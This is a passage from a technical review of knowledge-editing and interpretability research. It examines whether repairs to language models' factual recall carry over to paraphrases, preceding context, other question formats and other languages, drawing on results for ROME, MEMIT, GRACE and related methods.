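Retraining with a limit on weight changes worked almost perfectly on the original wording but failed on half of the paraphrases. ROME succeeded on nearly all of the paraphrases in the same model, so those failures must come from the editing method rather than from paraphrases using separate routes. Retraining without the limit worked on most paraphrases but also changed many answers about other subjects, so its success is weak evidence about what the paraphrases share. Rewriting knowledge neurons barely worked on any wording, so it is not a useful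 test of transfer.

Recent tests are stricter. In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) compared six editors in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They made between 839 and 1,301 edits to each model and counted a rephrasing as a success only if the model gave exactly the new answer. ROME lost nearly all its CounterFact edits in the two Llama models. In Qwen3-8B it succeeded on 98% of original wordings and 57% of rephrasings, but it also changed at least 80% of the answers that should have stayed the same.

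Another editing method, AlphaEdit, is designed to restrict its changes to directions that don't affect other knowledge. On CounterFact, it succeeded on 82% of original wordings and 13% of rephrasings in Llama-2-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 98% and 81%, but it also changed about two thirds of unrelated answers.

GRACE had the opposite fault. It keeps edits in a separate store and applies one only when the model's internal state closely matches a stored entry. In Llama-2-7B it worked well on the original wordings but gave the new answer to 0.3% of CounterFact rephrasings and to fewer than 9% in the other two test sets. It left other answers almost untouched because it applied its edits to so few prompts.

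Li and colleagues describe this as a problem of addressing: an editor must recognize when a prompt calls for an edit as well as write the right answer. Their own editor, ALOE, gives each edit a gate that opens when the state at one layer matches a learned pattern:

new layer output = old layer output + gate × written change

A gate is open when its value is near 1. In a sample of 256 CounterFact edits, gate values averaged 0.86 on original wordings but only 0.057 on rephrasings, so most failures on rephrasings happened before the written change could take effect. ALOE gave the new answer to 22% to 47% of rephrasings, depending on the model and test set.

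The model's states nevertheless contained enough information to recognize a rephrasing. In a separate test of detecting which queries called for an edit, a trained comparison of the states found 99% of them, but a direct comparison found only 18%. Two wordings can therefore produce quite different states that still encode the same request. A repair that depends on a close match between states would miss the second wording even if both led to the same stored fact.

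### A memory addressed by words

One type of model depends on wording by design. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) stores facts about users in a table attached to a language model. The model computes each entry's address from the last few tokens it has read, so a fact written after "My favorite spice is" is tied to those words rather than to the idea of a favourite spice.

Li wrote four facts into the model using one wording each, then tested five wordings of each fact, including the original. The model's first choice was right for 10 of the 20 prompts. Four of those 10 were the original wordings, so the model got 6 of the 16 rewordings right. Four of those six ended in the same two words as the original. For a fact written with "Stark Industries headquarters is in", the prompt "The Stark headquarters is in" worked, but "Stark is based in" did not. When Li wrote each fact using all five wordings,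 all 20 prompts succeeded, but this was not transfer because each wording had its own edit.

This memory is designed to respond to words rather than meaning, so its failures are not evidence about how ordinary models store facts. Yet it still worked on 38% of rewordings, because paraphrases often share words with the original. A repair that transfers to about a third of paraphrases could therefore still depend on surface wording. Paraphrases that share few words with the original are a better test.

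### Why later layers are more sensitive to wording

ROME has a milder form of the same problem, because its key comes from the subject's last token. In a model that reads from left to right, the key depends only on the subject and the words before it, so rewording the text after the subject doesn't affect the key, though moving the subject or changing the words before it can.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, measured this effect for 500 facts in GPT-J. The average cosine similarity between the keys for an original and a rephrased prompt fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Edits at later layers were also more sensitive to wording. On one set of 240 facts, the model answered 92.5% of rephrased questions correctly after edits at layer 5, but only 31.7% after edits at layer 20. In a separate test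 on CounterFact, layer 20 edits still succeeded 94% of the time on the original wording.

A researcher who tested only the original wording could easily miss the difference between these layers. The results suggest that repairs made at the subject's name are more likely to transfer when they are made in early layers. This finding does not apply to repairs made just before the answer, such as Jang and colleagues' steering vector, because they act on a different token.

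### Text before an edited question

A model normally answers a question in the middle of a document or conversation. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, tested edits by putting one sentence before the edited prompt. For example, if an edit changed Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence might mention basketball or something related to it, such as the basketball federation FIBA.

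An edit counted as successful only if the model's continuation contained the new answer but not the old one. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers, and CoRE is the researchers' own method.

| Sentence before the edited prompt | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Mentions the subject | 86.4% | 89.0% |
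| Mentions the old answer | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Mentions the new answer | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Mentions something related to the old answer | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Mentions something related to the new answer | 88.0% | 93.2% |

Unrelated text did much less harm. In a separate comparison that examined only the first ten tokens of the answer, MEMIT's edits succeeded 92–95% of the time after random text and 86.5% after text related to the old answer. When the user supplied the text in a chat, they succeeded 87–90% of the time after random text and 73.9% after related text. Jang and colleagues also found that unrelated text made little difference to recall, so the content of the added text seems to matter more than its length.

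The old answer can return because the edit leaves it in the model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* shows this by switching off a fixed pattern of weights in the edited layer. In GPT-2 XL, switching off 10% of the layer's weights made the model prefer the old answer again for 82% of the ROME edits that were not used to find the pattern. The same pattern worked for many different facts, so it could not have supplied the old answers. The paper concludes that an edit adds a strong signal that draws the attention of later layers away from the original fact.

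This limits what we can learn about repairs from edits. In Park and colleagues' test, a mention of basketball favours the stored fact, so it works against the edit but would probably help a repair. The harder test for a repair would be text related to the model's wrong answer.

CoRE reduces the problem by placing varied text before the prompt during the edit and penalizing differences between the resulting states. Newer editors also do better. Across six kinds of preceding text, *SUIT* (2025) reports average success rates of 74.5% for MEMIT, 91.0% for AlphaEdit and 93.7% for its own method. These gains suggest that many earlier failures came from how the editors worked. Edited models score almost perfectly on ordinary tests, so these tests can hide such failures, as *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) also argues.

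### Facts learned from a passage

A model can fail to recall an edited fact when text is added or when the text it learned the fact from is removed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on passages that each contained several new facts. The models learned to predict each word from everything before it, much as they do in ordinary training. The researchers then asked about the facts one at a time, without the passage.

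The later a fact appeared in its passage, the worse the models recalled it. Between the earliest and latest facts, scores for word overlap with the right answer fell by up to 56%, and scores for similarity of meaning fell by up to 38%. When Zhou and colleagues put the earlier part of the passage back in front of the question, making sure it did not contain the answer, the probability of the right answer almost fully recovered.

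Zhou and colleagues propose that training ties a new fact to everything the model was attending to at the time. Suppose a passage gives Messi's date of birth and later says that he won the 2022 World Cup. The update may link the World Cup to an internal state that combines Messi and the date. A question that mentions only Messi produces a different state, so the model answers from what it had learned before the update. They prove that this happens in a simplified transformer after one training step, when the model attends almost entirely to one relevant token and one incidental token.

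Simple remedies did not work well. Training on separate sentences helped slightly with later facts but hurt earlier ones, perhaps because words such as "he" lost their meaning. Training on paraphrases of the passage lowered accuracy at every position and did not stop the decline. Zhou and colleagues' own method, COIN, instead adds a penalty during training:

penalty = average difference between the prediction from all preceding text and the prediction from the last *k* tokens

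The model thus learns to make the same prediction with or without the distant text. A second penalty protects unrelated knowledge. COIN reduced the measured dependence on context by 45.2% and improved editing success by about a quarter over strong alternatives.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, argue instead that the preceding text makes a new fact look plausible, so training corrects the model too little, as if it had already partly learned the fact. They found that even before any editing, Qwen2.5-7B predicted later parts of a passage more easily than earlier parts, including when they shuffled the sentences. Their remedy randomly changes the distance to earlier sentences that the attention heads use during editing, so that the model relies less on those sentences. It improved results for five editing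 methods in two models.

A repair could supply the missing cue if the model has learned the fact but tied it to the passage, but there is little to recover if the model has hardly learned the fact. The recovery that Zhou and colleagues observed does not show which explanation is right, because a passage can make the right answer more probable even in a model that has never learned it. Giving the unedited model the same passage and question would show how much of the recovery came from the passage alone.

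Models also learn facts in ordinary training by predicting the next word of a passage, so context reliance could explain some natural recall errors, including cases in which Calderon and colleagues' models reproduced a fact in its original context but could not answer questions about it. But Zhou and colleagues studied brief training on single passages, while a well-known fact usually appears in many contexts during ordinary training.

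### Facts used as one step of a larger question

A question can also require an edited fact without asking for it directly. He and colleagues tested this in GPT-J with questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The model must first identify the Burj Khalifa and then find its country. Earlier research suggests that models complete the first step in early layers and the second in later ones.

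A single edit may therefore be in the wrong layer for a two-step question, such as which country the world's tallest building is in. If ROME edits layer 5 to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain, the model has already passed that layer by the time it identifies the building, so it cannot use the new location. An edit at layer 20 avoids this problem, but if it makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the change may come too late for the model to look up the tower's country.

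He and colleagues tried copying each edit into several layers. The table's middle columns show accuracy on two-step questions, and the last column shows how often the model kept the correct answer for similar subjects in CounterFact.

| Edited layers | Edited fact needed first | Edited fact needed second | Average | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 69.3% |
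| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

Six copies raised average accuracy by 15.5 percentage points over a single edit at layer 5. All of the gain came from questions that needed the edited fact in the second step. Accuracy fell on questions that needed it in the first step, partly because the model often stopped at the intermediate answer, giving "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". The copies also did serious damage elsewhere (last column) and made the model's writing more repetitive.

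A repair at one early layer could fail on two-step questions for the same reason, even if it worked on every paraphrase of the single-step question. The diagnosis would correctly identify the layer where the model usually looks up the fact, but the model would need the fact at a different layer to answer the two-step question. Copying the repair into later layers might help, although the damage from six ROME edits suggests that each copy would have to be much weaker.

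### How the results bear on the three views

These experiments most strongly support the view that transfer may fail because of the editing tool. Changing only the editor raised success on the CounterFact paraphrases from half to nearly all. ROME's success at early layers also makes it unlikely that every wording has a completely separate route, although such a strong edit may override routes that a repair would not affect. Chen and colleagues' erasures often affected only one wording, which still supports some separation. Both results could be right if wordings share early processing of the subject and diverge later.

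The two-step questions better support the separate-routes view, since the model seems to need the same fact at different depths. Context reliance fits the shared-fact view better if the passage restores access to something the model has stored, but the experiments have not shown that it does.

Only the work on false statements in prompts started with errors that the model could answer correctly in other contexts, and its intervention suppressed copying instead of restoring recall. The swap test would require fitting a native repair to the "Review" and question prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues did not do this, so it is unclear whether those prompts needed different heads or only a stronger setting on the same ones.

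## Evidence from different question formats

A new question format changes the model's task as well as the wording, so a repair could work on every paraphrase of an open question and still fail when the same question is asked with four answer options.

The most detailed evidence is in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, in which Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) studied how models learn and recall the same facts in different formats. They concluded that models often do not draw on a single store of facts the way a database does, though they did not repair any errors.

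### Learning a fact in one format

In the first experiment, Elhelo and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B at 105 checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during training. They used 230 facts of five kinds, such as capitals and the instruments musicians play, and tested them in six formats with ten wordings each.

If the model kept each fact in one store, then learning it in any format should make it available in every other format the model can handle. For each fact and format, the researchers therefore worked out when the fact was due:

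due checkpoint = the later of (first checkpoint at which the model knows the fact in another format) and (first checkpoint at which it can handle this format)

The model counted as knowing a fact if its probability for the right answer was more than 60% of the way from chance to certainty, which is above 70% with four options. It counted as able to handle a format if it knew at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

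Of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could be tested, 47.9% missed their due checkpoint. The figure for a larger model with 32 billion parameters was 50.3%. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

| Format | Example | Training step at which the model could handle it | Facts known by the due checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 | 31.9% |
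| Fill-in-the-blank | "The capital city of France is ___." | 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four cities to choose from | 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is not the capital of France? | 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | "The capital city of France is Paris." | Last stage of pretraining | 65.3% |

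These failures are weaker evidence against a shared store than they appear. Most checkpoints were about 14,000 training steps apart, and a fact that appeared one checkpoint late counted as a failure, as did one that never appeared. A model that recalls only a quarter of the facts in a format may also still be learning the format. Changing the 60% threshold to 40% or 80% made little difference in the smaller model, but at 80% the larger model's failure rate fell to 33.5%, with fewer combinations left to test.

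The order in which the model learned the formats also mattered. Facts it knew in completion form were ready on time in other formats in 62–94% of cases, depending on the format. For facts it knew in either multiple-choice form, the range was only 3–42%, excluding true-or-false questions. Choosing an answer takes less knowledge than producing one, because a model can rule out the other options. Some apparent failures may therefore involve facts the model had only partly learned.

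Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether fact and format affect the answer independently, by splitting the right answer's log probability into parts:

log probability = average + effect of fact + effect of format + interaction of fact and format + variation between wordings

If all question formats drew on one store of facts, and fact and format had independent effects, the interaction between fact and format should be zero. It explained 4% of the variance early in training and 23% in the final model. In the final model, wording differences within a format explained 39%, the fact itself 35% and the format 3%.

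A shared store could still produce an interaction on this scale. Suppose one format is harder than another and divides the odds of a right answer by six for every fact. A 90% chance of a right answer would fall to 60%, a loss of one third, while a 60% chance would fall to 20%, a loss of two thirds. The test would show an interaction even though the harder format lowered the odds by the same factor for both facts. The wrong options may also contribute, since the researchers drew them at random and some sets are easier to rule out than others.

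### Removing a fact from one format

In the second experiment, the researchers looked for the components behind each combination of fact and format. They used four finished models from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They dropped the completion format because it does not suit chat models, and added questions that combine two facts.

For each combination they trained a mask, which is a set of switches, one for every attention head and MLP neuron, that marks some components as selected. Training adjusts the switches to meet four aims. For France's capital as an open question, these are:

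- **Necessary.** Switching off the selected components should reduce the probability of "Paris" to chance.
- **Sufficient.** The researchers replace "France" with meaningless letters, so that the model cannot tell which country the question is about. Copying in the selected components' activity from the intact question should bring "Paris" back.
- **Specific.** Neither intervention should affect France's capital in other formats, or other countries' capitals in open questions.
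- **Sparse.** The mask should select as few components as possible.

Training minimizes the sum of the four corresponding errors:

total error = necessity error + sufficiency error + specificity error + 10 × share of components selected

The paper's main example covers the official languages of 22 countries in OLMo-2-7B. Removing the components for one fact in one format cut accuracy on that combination by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy changed by no more than 8% for the same fact in other formats and for other facts in the same format. Patching the components back into questions without the country's name recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. The researchers measured these effects on wordings they had not used in training, so the selected components did not depend on one phrasing.

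In the main experiment, the masks for one fact could not share components. When Elhelo and colleagues removed this restriction, the sets for two formats still shared only about 5% of their combined neurons. Random sets would share about 0.4%, so there may be a small common core. Low overlap alone would mean little, since circuits with few shared connections can be interchangeable, but the researchers also tested each set on the other formats.

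Some formats were easier to separate than others. The researchers scored each mask by averaging three quantities: the accuracy that remained on its own combination, the change in other facts, and the change in other formats. A score of zero means perfect separation. The average was 0.11 for formats in which the model produces an answer and 0.21 for those in which it judges or chooses. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.15, close to open questions at 0.12, so most of the difference came from true-or-false and negative multiple-choice questions. A high score does not necessarily mean that formats share components, because a mask that removed only 40% of the accuracy above chance and harmed nothing else would score 0.2.

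### Whether the masks rule out a shared store

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that the components they found are each specific to one fact in one format. If a model instead kept each fact in one store and read it out through separate circuitry for each format, removing the store should harm the fact in every format, and removing a format's circuitry should harm every fact in that format. They observed neither effect.

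That is a fair description of the selected components, but we can infer little from it about the rest of the network. Training penalized masks that affected other formats, so it would have tended to avoid a shared store if there was one. The experiment shows that a model contains small sets of components that matter for one fact in one format. The model could also have a shared store, with these components adding just enough to make "Paris" the top answer. The query-specific neurons that Chen, Cao and colleagues found are better evidence on this point, because their search did not penalize sharing.

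Two further tests would help settle the question. Researchers could train a mask to remove a fact from every format at once and see whether a small set of components is enough. They could also train masks to separate two groups of wordings within one format. If these masks worked just as well, the method could probably separate almost any two groups of prompts, and its success with formats would mean less.

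An editing experiment suggests that question formats do share something. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) changed the sports that three models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. They always trained on sentences of the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of" and varied which components the training could change. In one version, training could change only the MLP layers where the athlete's sport first becomes readable from the model's internal state. In others, it could change components that causal tracing had identified, or the whole model.

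Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions about the athletes. Their accuracy exceeded that of the other versions by more than 40%. After edits guided by causal tracing, a simple classifier could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers. The choice of layers made little difference in a second task, which reassigned all the players of one sport to another, such as basketball players to golf. A model could perhaps make that change late in the network by replacing one sport's name with another.

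These edits inserted false answers and may have been strong enough to override several routes. But if each format had its own store, training on one sentence form probably wouldn't change multiple-choice answers at all. The result also suggests that repairing the early lookup of a subject is more likely to work across formats than repairing the later steps that produce an answer.

Elhelo and colleagues' results are also only indirect evidence about repairs because their removal experiment used only facts that the model already answered well in all formats, so it included no recall errors. If a model needs format-specific components to express a fact, a recall error might arise because the model never developed those components for one format. A repair would then have no such components to locate or strengthen, and would have to produce the answer through another route.

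The patching test is closer to a repair than the removals are, because it restores a missing answer. It mostly failed to do so in other formats, although in Gemma-2-27B, patching the components for fill-in-the-blank questions about official languages recovered 45% of the accuracy on open questions. Because the researchers had trained the masks not to help other formats, these results are weak evidence of how an ordinary repair would behave.

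The researchers note that the facts they tested are well known and fit a simple pattern of subject, relation and answer. They also note that they did not count how many different sets of components could support the same fact in the same format. Patching a set can restore an answer, they add, but other components may also contribute to it.

### Reasoning around a damaged route

Step-by-step reasoning can partly make up for the removed components. Elhelo and colleagues removed the same components as before but let the models write up to 200 tokens of reasoning before answering. On questions about landmarks and their countries, the removal cut Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly and by 12–30% when it reasoned first.

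The researchers suggest that reasoning brings in components that normally serve other formats. For example, a model answering a multiple-choice question about the Kharga Oasis might first write that the oasis is in Egypt. It would then have produced the answer much as it would for an open question, and would only need to match it to an option. To test this, the researchers removed the components for one other format per fact, choosing the format whose removal did the most harm. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% for answers with reasoning.

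This second comparison is uneven because the researchers had trained the masks not to affect direct answers in other formats, but had not protected answers that followed reasoning. A longer answer also gives any damage more chances to cause a mistake. In the first comparison, which is more reliable, the model could still retrieve many of the facts after losing the components that its direct answers depended on. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning recovers many facts that models fail to recall directly.

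When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning can hide a repair's failure to carry over to another question format. Suppose a repair works only on open questions. While reasoning about a multiple-choice question, the model may turn it into an open one, answer that correctly and then choose the right option. The repair would be useful in practice, but it would not have fixed how the model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Researchers who want to know which components the formats share also need to test answers given without reasoning.

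### Right answers in the wrong form

Some errors in a new format have little to do with how the model looks up the fact. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B further training on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, then tested it on general trivia. Its accuracy on open trivia questions, counting only exact matches with a listed answer, fell from 65% to 44%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts barely changed.

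They then examined 300 trivia questions that the model answered correctly before the medical training but incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of cases the new answer was too long or in the wrong form. The answers in the medical training data included explanations, so the model may have learned to add them. Putting four solved examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers.

Only about 232 of the errors were mismatches of length or form, so to recover 270 answers, the examples must also have fixed at least about 38 of the other 68 errors. Some of those 68 were valid answers that the strict scoring rejected, but others named the wrong person or thing, so a few may have been real failures of recall that a better prompt could fix.

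The model therefore still stored most of the lost answers but failed to express them. Repairing the components that look up facts would have targeted the wrong step, and adding four examples to the prompt was a much simpler remedy. Further training caused these errors, so the proportions may differ for errors with other causes.

Strict scoring could likewise make a successful repair look like a failure if the model gave the right answer in the new format but added a sentence of explanation. Elhelo and colleagues guarded against this in their removal experiment by accepting differences in spacing and capital letters and checking the next few tokens. In their training experiment, however, they measured only the probability of the answer's first token. This may be one reason completion had the lowest rate of any format, since "The capital city of France is" can continue correctly with many words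 other than "Paris".

### Knowledge edits tested in other formats

*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing repairs across formats. Tests of editing methods often include questions the model can already answer. On three common test sets, Llama2-7B got 37–61% right before any edit. Huang and colleagues instead collected about 2,000 questions that each of three models answered wrongly, and used seven editing methods to insert the correct answers.

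They then asked about the same facts in rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed form. The models had answered some of these questions correctly even before the edits, so at least some of the original mistakes were probably recall errors. The number is uncertain because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Other mistakes were certainly not recall errors, because the facts had changed after the model's training.

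Six of the seven methods improved accuracy in the other formats only slightly or made it worse. The seventh put the correct fact in the prompt without changing the model. GRACE, the method that stores its edits separately, was among the best on the original questions but lowered accuracy in every other format. Separate routes cannot explain that drop, because an edit to one route should leave the others unchanged, so GRACE itself must have caused some of it.

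*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested edits across a wider range of difficulty. Each edit taught a model the result of a recent cancer trial, such as whether one treatment was superior to, inferior to or no different from another. The researchers made 283 edits, in weekly batches, to each of five models with four or eight billion parameters. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, for MEMOIR, an editor that stores edits in a separate memory, and for three methods that continue the model's training.

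| Question | MEMOIR | Continued training |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | +60 | +49 |
| Reworded comparison | +51 | +36 |
| Comparison with the treatments in reverse order ("relational") | +14 | +19 |
| Comparison as an open question ("compositional") | −1 | About 0 |
| Request to recommend a treatment ("operational") | −2 | About 0 |

Putting the right evidence in the prompt raised scores by 20 to 50 points on every kind of question, so the later questions were not simply too hard. The pattern was similar outside medicine. On general facts from Wikidata, MEMOIR gained 52 points on the original questions and 38 on rewordings, but lost about one point on questions that required several steps.

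Rewording the question therefore did much less harm than changing what the model had to do with the fact. One explanation is that the edits taught the model to attach a label, such as "superior", to a pair of treatments. That label does not help answer an open question, and it is wrong when the treatments swap places, unless the right answer is "no difference". That was the right answer in 43% of all the comparisons in the benchmark, so even the 14-point gain on reversed questions may come partly from the label. A repair fitted on multiple-choice questions could have the same weakness if it made a particular letter more likely instead of the answer that letter stood for.

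The models had probably not been trained on the trial results before the edits, so they had no earlier way to recall the answer when the question format changed. Repairing recall of a fact that a model already stores might carry over to new formats, even though these edits did not.

### Steering the same heads in different directions

Work on steering vectors suggests a more specific reason a repair might fail in a new format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four models examples of simple word relations, such as opposites or past tenses, as open questions and as multiple choice. They used activation patching to find the attention heads that most affected the models' answers, then summed those heads' outputs into a vector for each relation and format.

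For the same relation, the vectors from the two formats were nearly at right angles. But when the researchers patched activity from one format into the other, the same heads mattered. In the swap test, the location would then be right, but the repair would need a different direction for each format.

They also tried the vectors on prompts that mixed two tasks, finding opposites and translating into French. For the word "salty", Llama-3.1-70B favoured a French translation. A vector from open English questions about opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from multiple-choice questions had captured the form of the answer along with the task. The multiple-choice answers in the examples began with an opening bracket, so this vector instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

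Opiełka and colleagues then built vectors from a different set of heads, chosen because their activity was similar for the same relation in any format. The vector from open questions raised "sweet" by 49 points, and the one from multiple choice raised it by 35. Across the experiments, these vectors usually had weaker effects than the first kind when the formats matched, but more consistent effects when the formats differed. They did little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem to strengthen a signal that is already present.

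This kind of vector might help correct a recall error in which the model represents the right answer but gives another. However, the study tested word relations, not stored facts, and did not try to correct wrong answers to factual questions. The same method could help choose heads for a repair by comparing their activity across formats on questions the model answers correctly, but the repair would probably be weaker in the original format.

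## Evidence from other languages

Translating a question changes it more than rewording or reformatting it does. The subject's name may share no letters with the original, and the model has to answer in different words. Even so, Lu and colleagues' steering vectors and Sun and colleagues' retrained attention heads helped in several languages at once. However, corrections that researchers write into a model's weights in one language often fail in another.

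Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used the mathematics of ROME and related editors to explain why. They edited Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B in English and tested the edits in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The edits inserted new answers rather than repairing recall errors.

### How much of an English edit reaches Hindi

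ROME rewrites one matrix, *W*, in one MLP layer so that the subject's key, the pattern of activity its name produces, leads to a new output, the value. ROME finds the value by searching for an output that makes the model give the new answer. The difference between the value and the current output is the residual, which is the change the edit has to make. With 1 standing for English:

*r*<sub>1</sub> = *v*<sub>1</sub> − *W* *k*<sub>1</sub>

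ROME then writes this change into the matrix:

new *W* = *W* + *r*<sub>1</sub> × (*k*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> *C*<sup>−1</sup>) / (*k*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> *C*<sup>−1</sup> *k*<sub>1</sub>)

The matrix *C* records which patterns of activity are common in ordinary text. Its inverse gives those patterns less weight, so the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible. When the input is the English key, the fraction equals 1, and the edit changes the matrix's output by exactly *r*<sub>1</sub>.

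The same name in Hindi produces a different key, *k*<sub>2</sub>. The edited matrix then gives:

new output = old output + α *r*<sub>1</sub>

α = (*u* · *k*<sub>2</sub>) / (*u* · *k*<sub>1</sub>)

Here *u* is the English key multiplied by the inverse of *C*, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. So α is the share of the English edit that reaches the Hindi prompt. In Llama, α for German peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 of 32, while for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 at every layer.

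### The direction of the change

A native Hindi edit would make its own change, *r*<sub>2</sub>. The gap is the difference between that change and what the English edit delivers:

gap = *r*<sub>2</sub> − α *r*<sub>1</sub>

Verma and colleagues split *r*<sub>2</sub> into a part that lies along the English change and a part at right angles (orthogonal) to it:

*r*<sub>2</sub> = γ *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>⊥</sub>

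Substituting this into the gap gives (γ − α) *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>⊥</sub>. Because the two parts are at right angles, their squared lengths add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem. Measured relative to the length of the English change:

squared gap = (γ − α)² + (length of *r*<sub>⊥</sub> / length of *r*<sub>1</sub>)²

Suppose the English edit is a push of one unit due east. On average, at layer 20 of Llama, a native Hindi edit would push 0.231 units east and 0.901 units north, where "north" stands for whatever orthogonal direction a given fact needs. The English edit delivers only 0.025 units east. Approximately, then:

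squared gap ≈ (0.231 − 0.025)² + 0.901² ≈ 0.042 + 0.812 ≈ 0.85

This is approximate because squaring averages is not the same as averaging squares. With no edit, the squared gap would be about 0.87, so the English edit closes little more than 1% of it. Even if α matched γ exactly, 0.81 would remain, because the edit cannot reduce the part of the gap that is perpendicular to its direction.

The researchers then tried to bring the languages closer together. They trained layers 16 to 25 further so that translations of the same fact produced similar internal states at the subject's name. For Hindi, α rose to 0.618, while γ rose only to 0.261 and the orthogonal part grew to 0.952:

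squared gap ≈ (0.261 − 0.618)² + 0.952² ≈ 0.127 + 0.906 ≈ 1.03

More of the English edit now reaches Hindi, but it goes too far east and still adds nothing to the north. By this measure, the edit leaves Hindi slightly worse off than no edit, which would give a squared gap of about 0.97.

### Whether the gap explains the failures

Verma and colleagues measured behaviour with the usual CounterFact score, the percentage of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The table lists ROME's CounterFact scores alongside squared gaps calculated, as above, from the published averages.

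| Language tested | Squared gap before alignment | Squared gap after | Score before alignment | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.90 | 0.88 | 72.62 | 61.17 |
| Hindi | 0.85 | 1.03 | 49.61 | 50.19 |
| Urdu | 0.81 | 0.97 | 46.70 | 59.22 |
| Chinese | 0.98 | 1.00 | 33.59 | 39.51 |

The gap predicts these scores poorly. In German it narrowed slightly while the score fell by 11 points, and in Urdu it widened while the score rose by more than 12. The gap is measured relative to the length of the English change, which the alignment training may have altered, so gaps from before and after training are only roughly comparable. But even without alignment, the gap was only weakly correlated with the advantage of a native edit over an English one. Across layers 12 to 24, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18, depending on the language, so the gap accounted for at most about 3% of the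 variation.

The English results are another reason for doubt. The gap is zero by construction for the English key, yet ROME scored only 50.78 in English. A mismatch between languages cannot explain why half of the edits failed there, and whatever caused those failures may also have caused many of the failures in Hindi.

For the same reason, ROME's English score is a poor baseline for judging transfer. Dividing the German score by the English one gives a ratio of 1.43, as if edits worked better after translation. The Hindi score of 49.61 is also hard to interpret. On average, the English edits barely changed the model's preference between the two Hindi answers, moving it very slightly towards the old one. Unless large gains and losses cancelled out, the model must already have preferred the "new" answer for about half the facts before any edit, perhaps because it did not strongly favour either.

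### Different changes for the same fact

The orthogonal part was large in every language, but this does not show that the languages store the fact separately. ROME finds *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> in separate searches, and many different changes to a layer's output might lead to the same answer, so *r*<sub>2</sub> is not necessarily the only change that would work in Hindi. The Hindi change also has to produce a Hindi word.

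A small control experiment in the same paper supports this caution. For 21 facts, Verma and colleagues compared the change for an English prompt with the changes for an English paraphrase, a reversed English statement and four translations. The orthogonal part was already 0.718 for the paraphrase, compared with 0.829 for the reversed statement, 0.826 for German, 0.941 for Hindi and 1.031 for Chinese.

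Combining these figures with γ gives a rough cosine similarity between each change and the original English one. The similarity is about 0.61 for the English paraphrase, 0.58 for German, 0.36 for Chinese and 0.24 for Hindi. The change for German is therefore about as close to the original as the change for the English paraphrase. The changes for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese differ from the original by clearly more than rewording alone would explain, but much of the mismatch between languages also appears between English paraphrases.

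Choosing a better layer reduces the mismatch but does not remove it. For each of 82 facts in each language, the researchers picked whichever of seven layers gave the smallest orthogonal part. For Hindi, this reduced the average from 0.895 at layer 20 to 0.801. The best layer for Hindi ranged from 4 to 24, and no single layer was best for more than 27 of the 82 facts. This selection used information from the Hindi edits, so an editor working only in English could not do as well. The results also fit Hase and colleagues' finding that the layer where tracing locates a fact poorly predicts where an edit will work.

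The researchers also could not predict the change needed in another language from the English change. They tried three prediction methods, and at layer 20 none explained more than 4% of the variation. This rules out a simple conversion from English edits to Hindi ones, but a method that also used the prompt or the language might do better.

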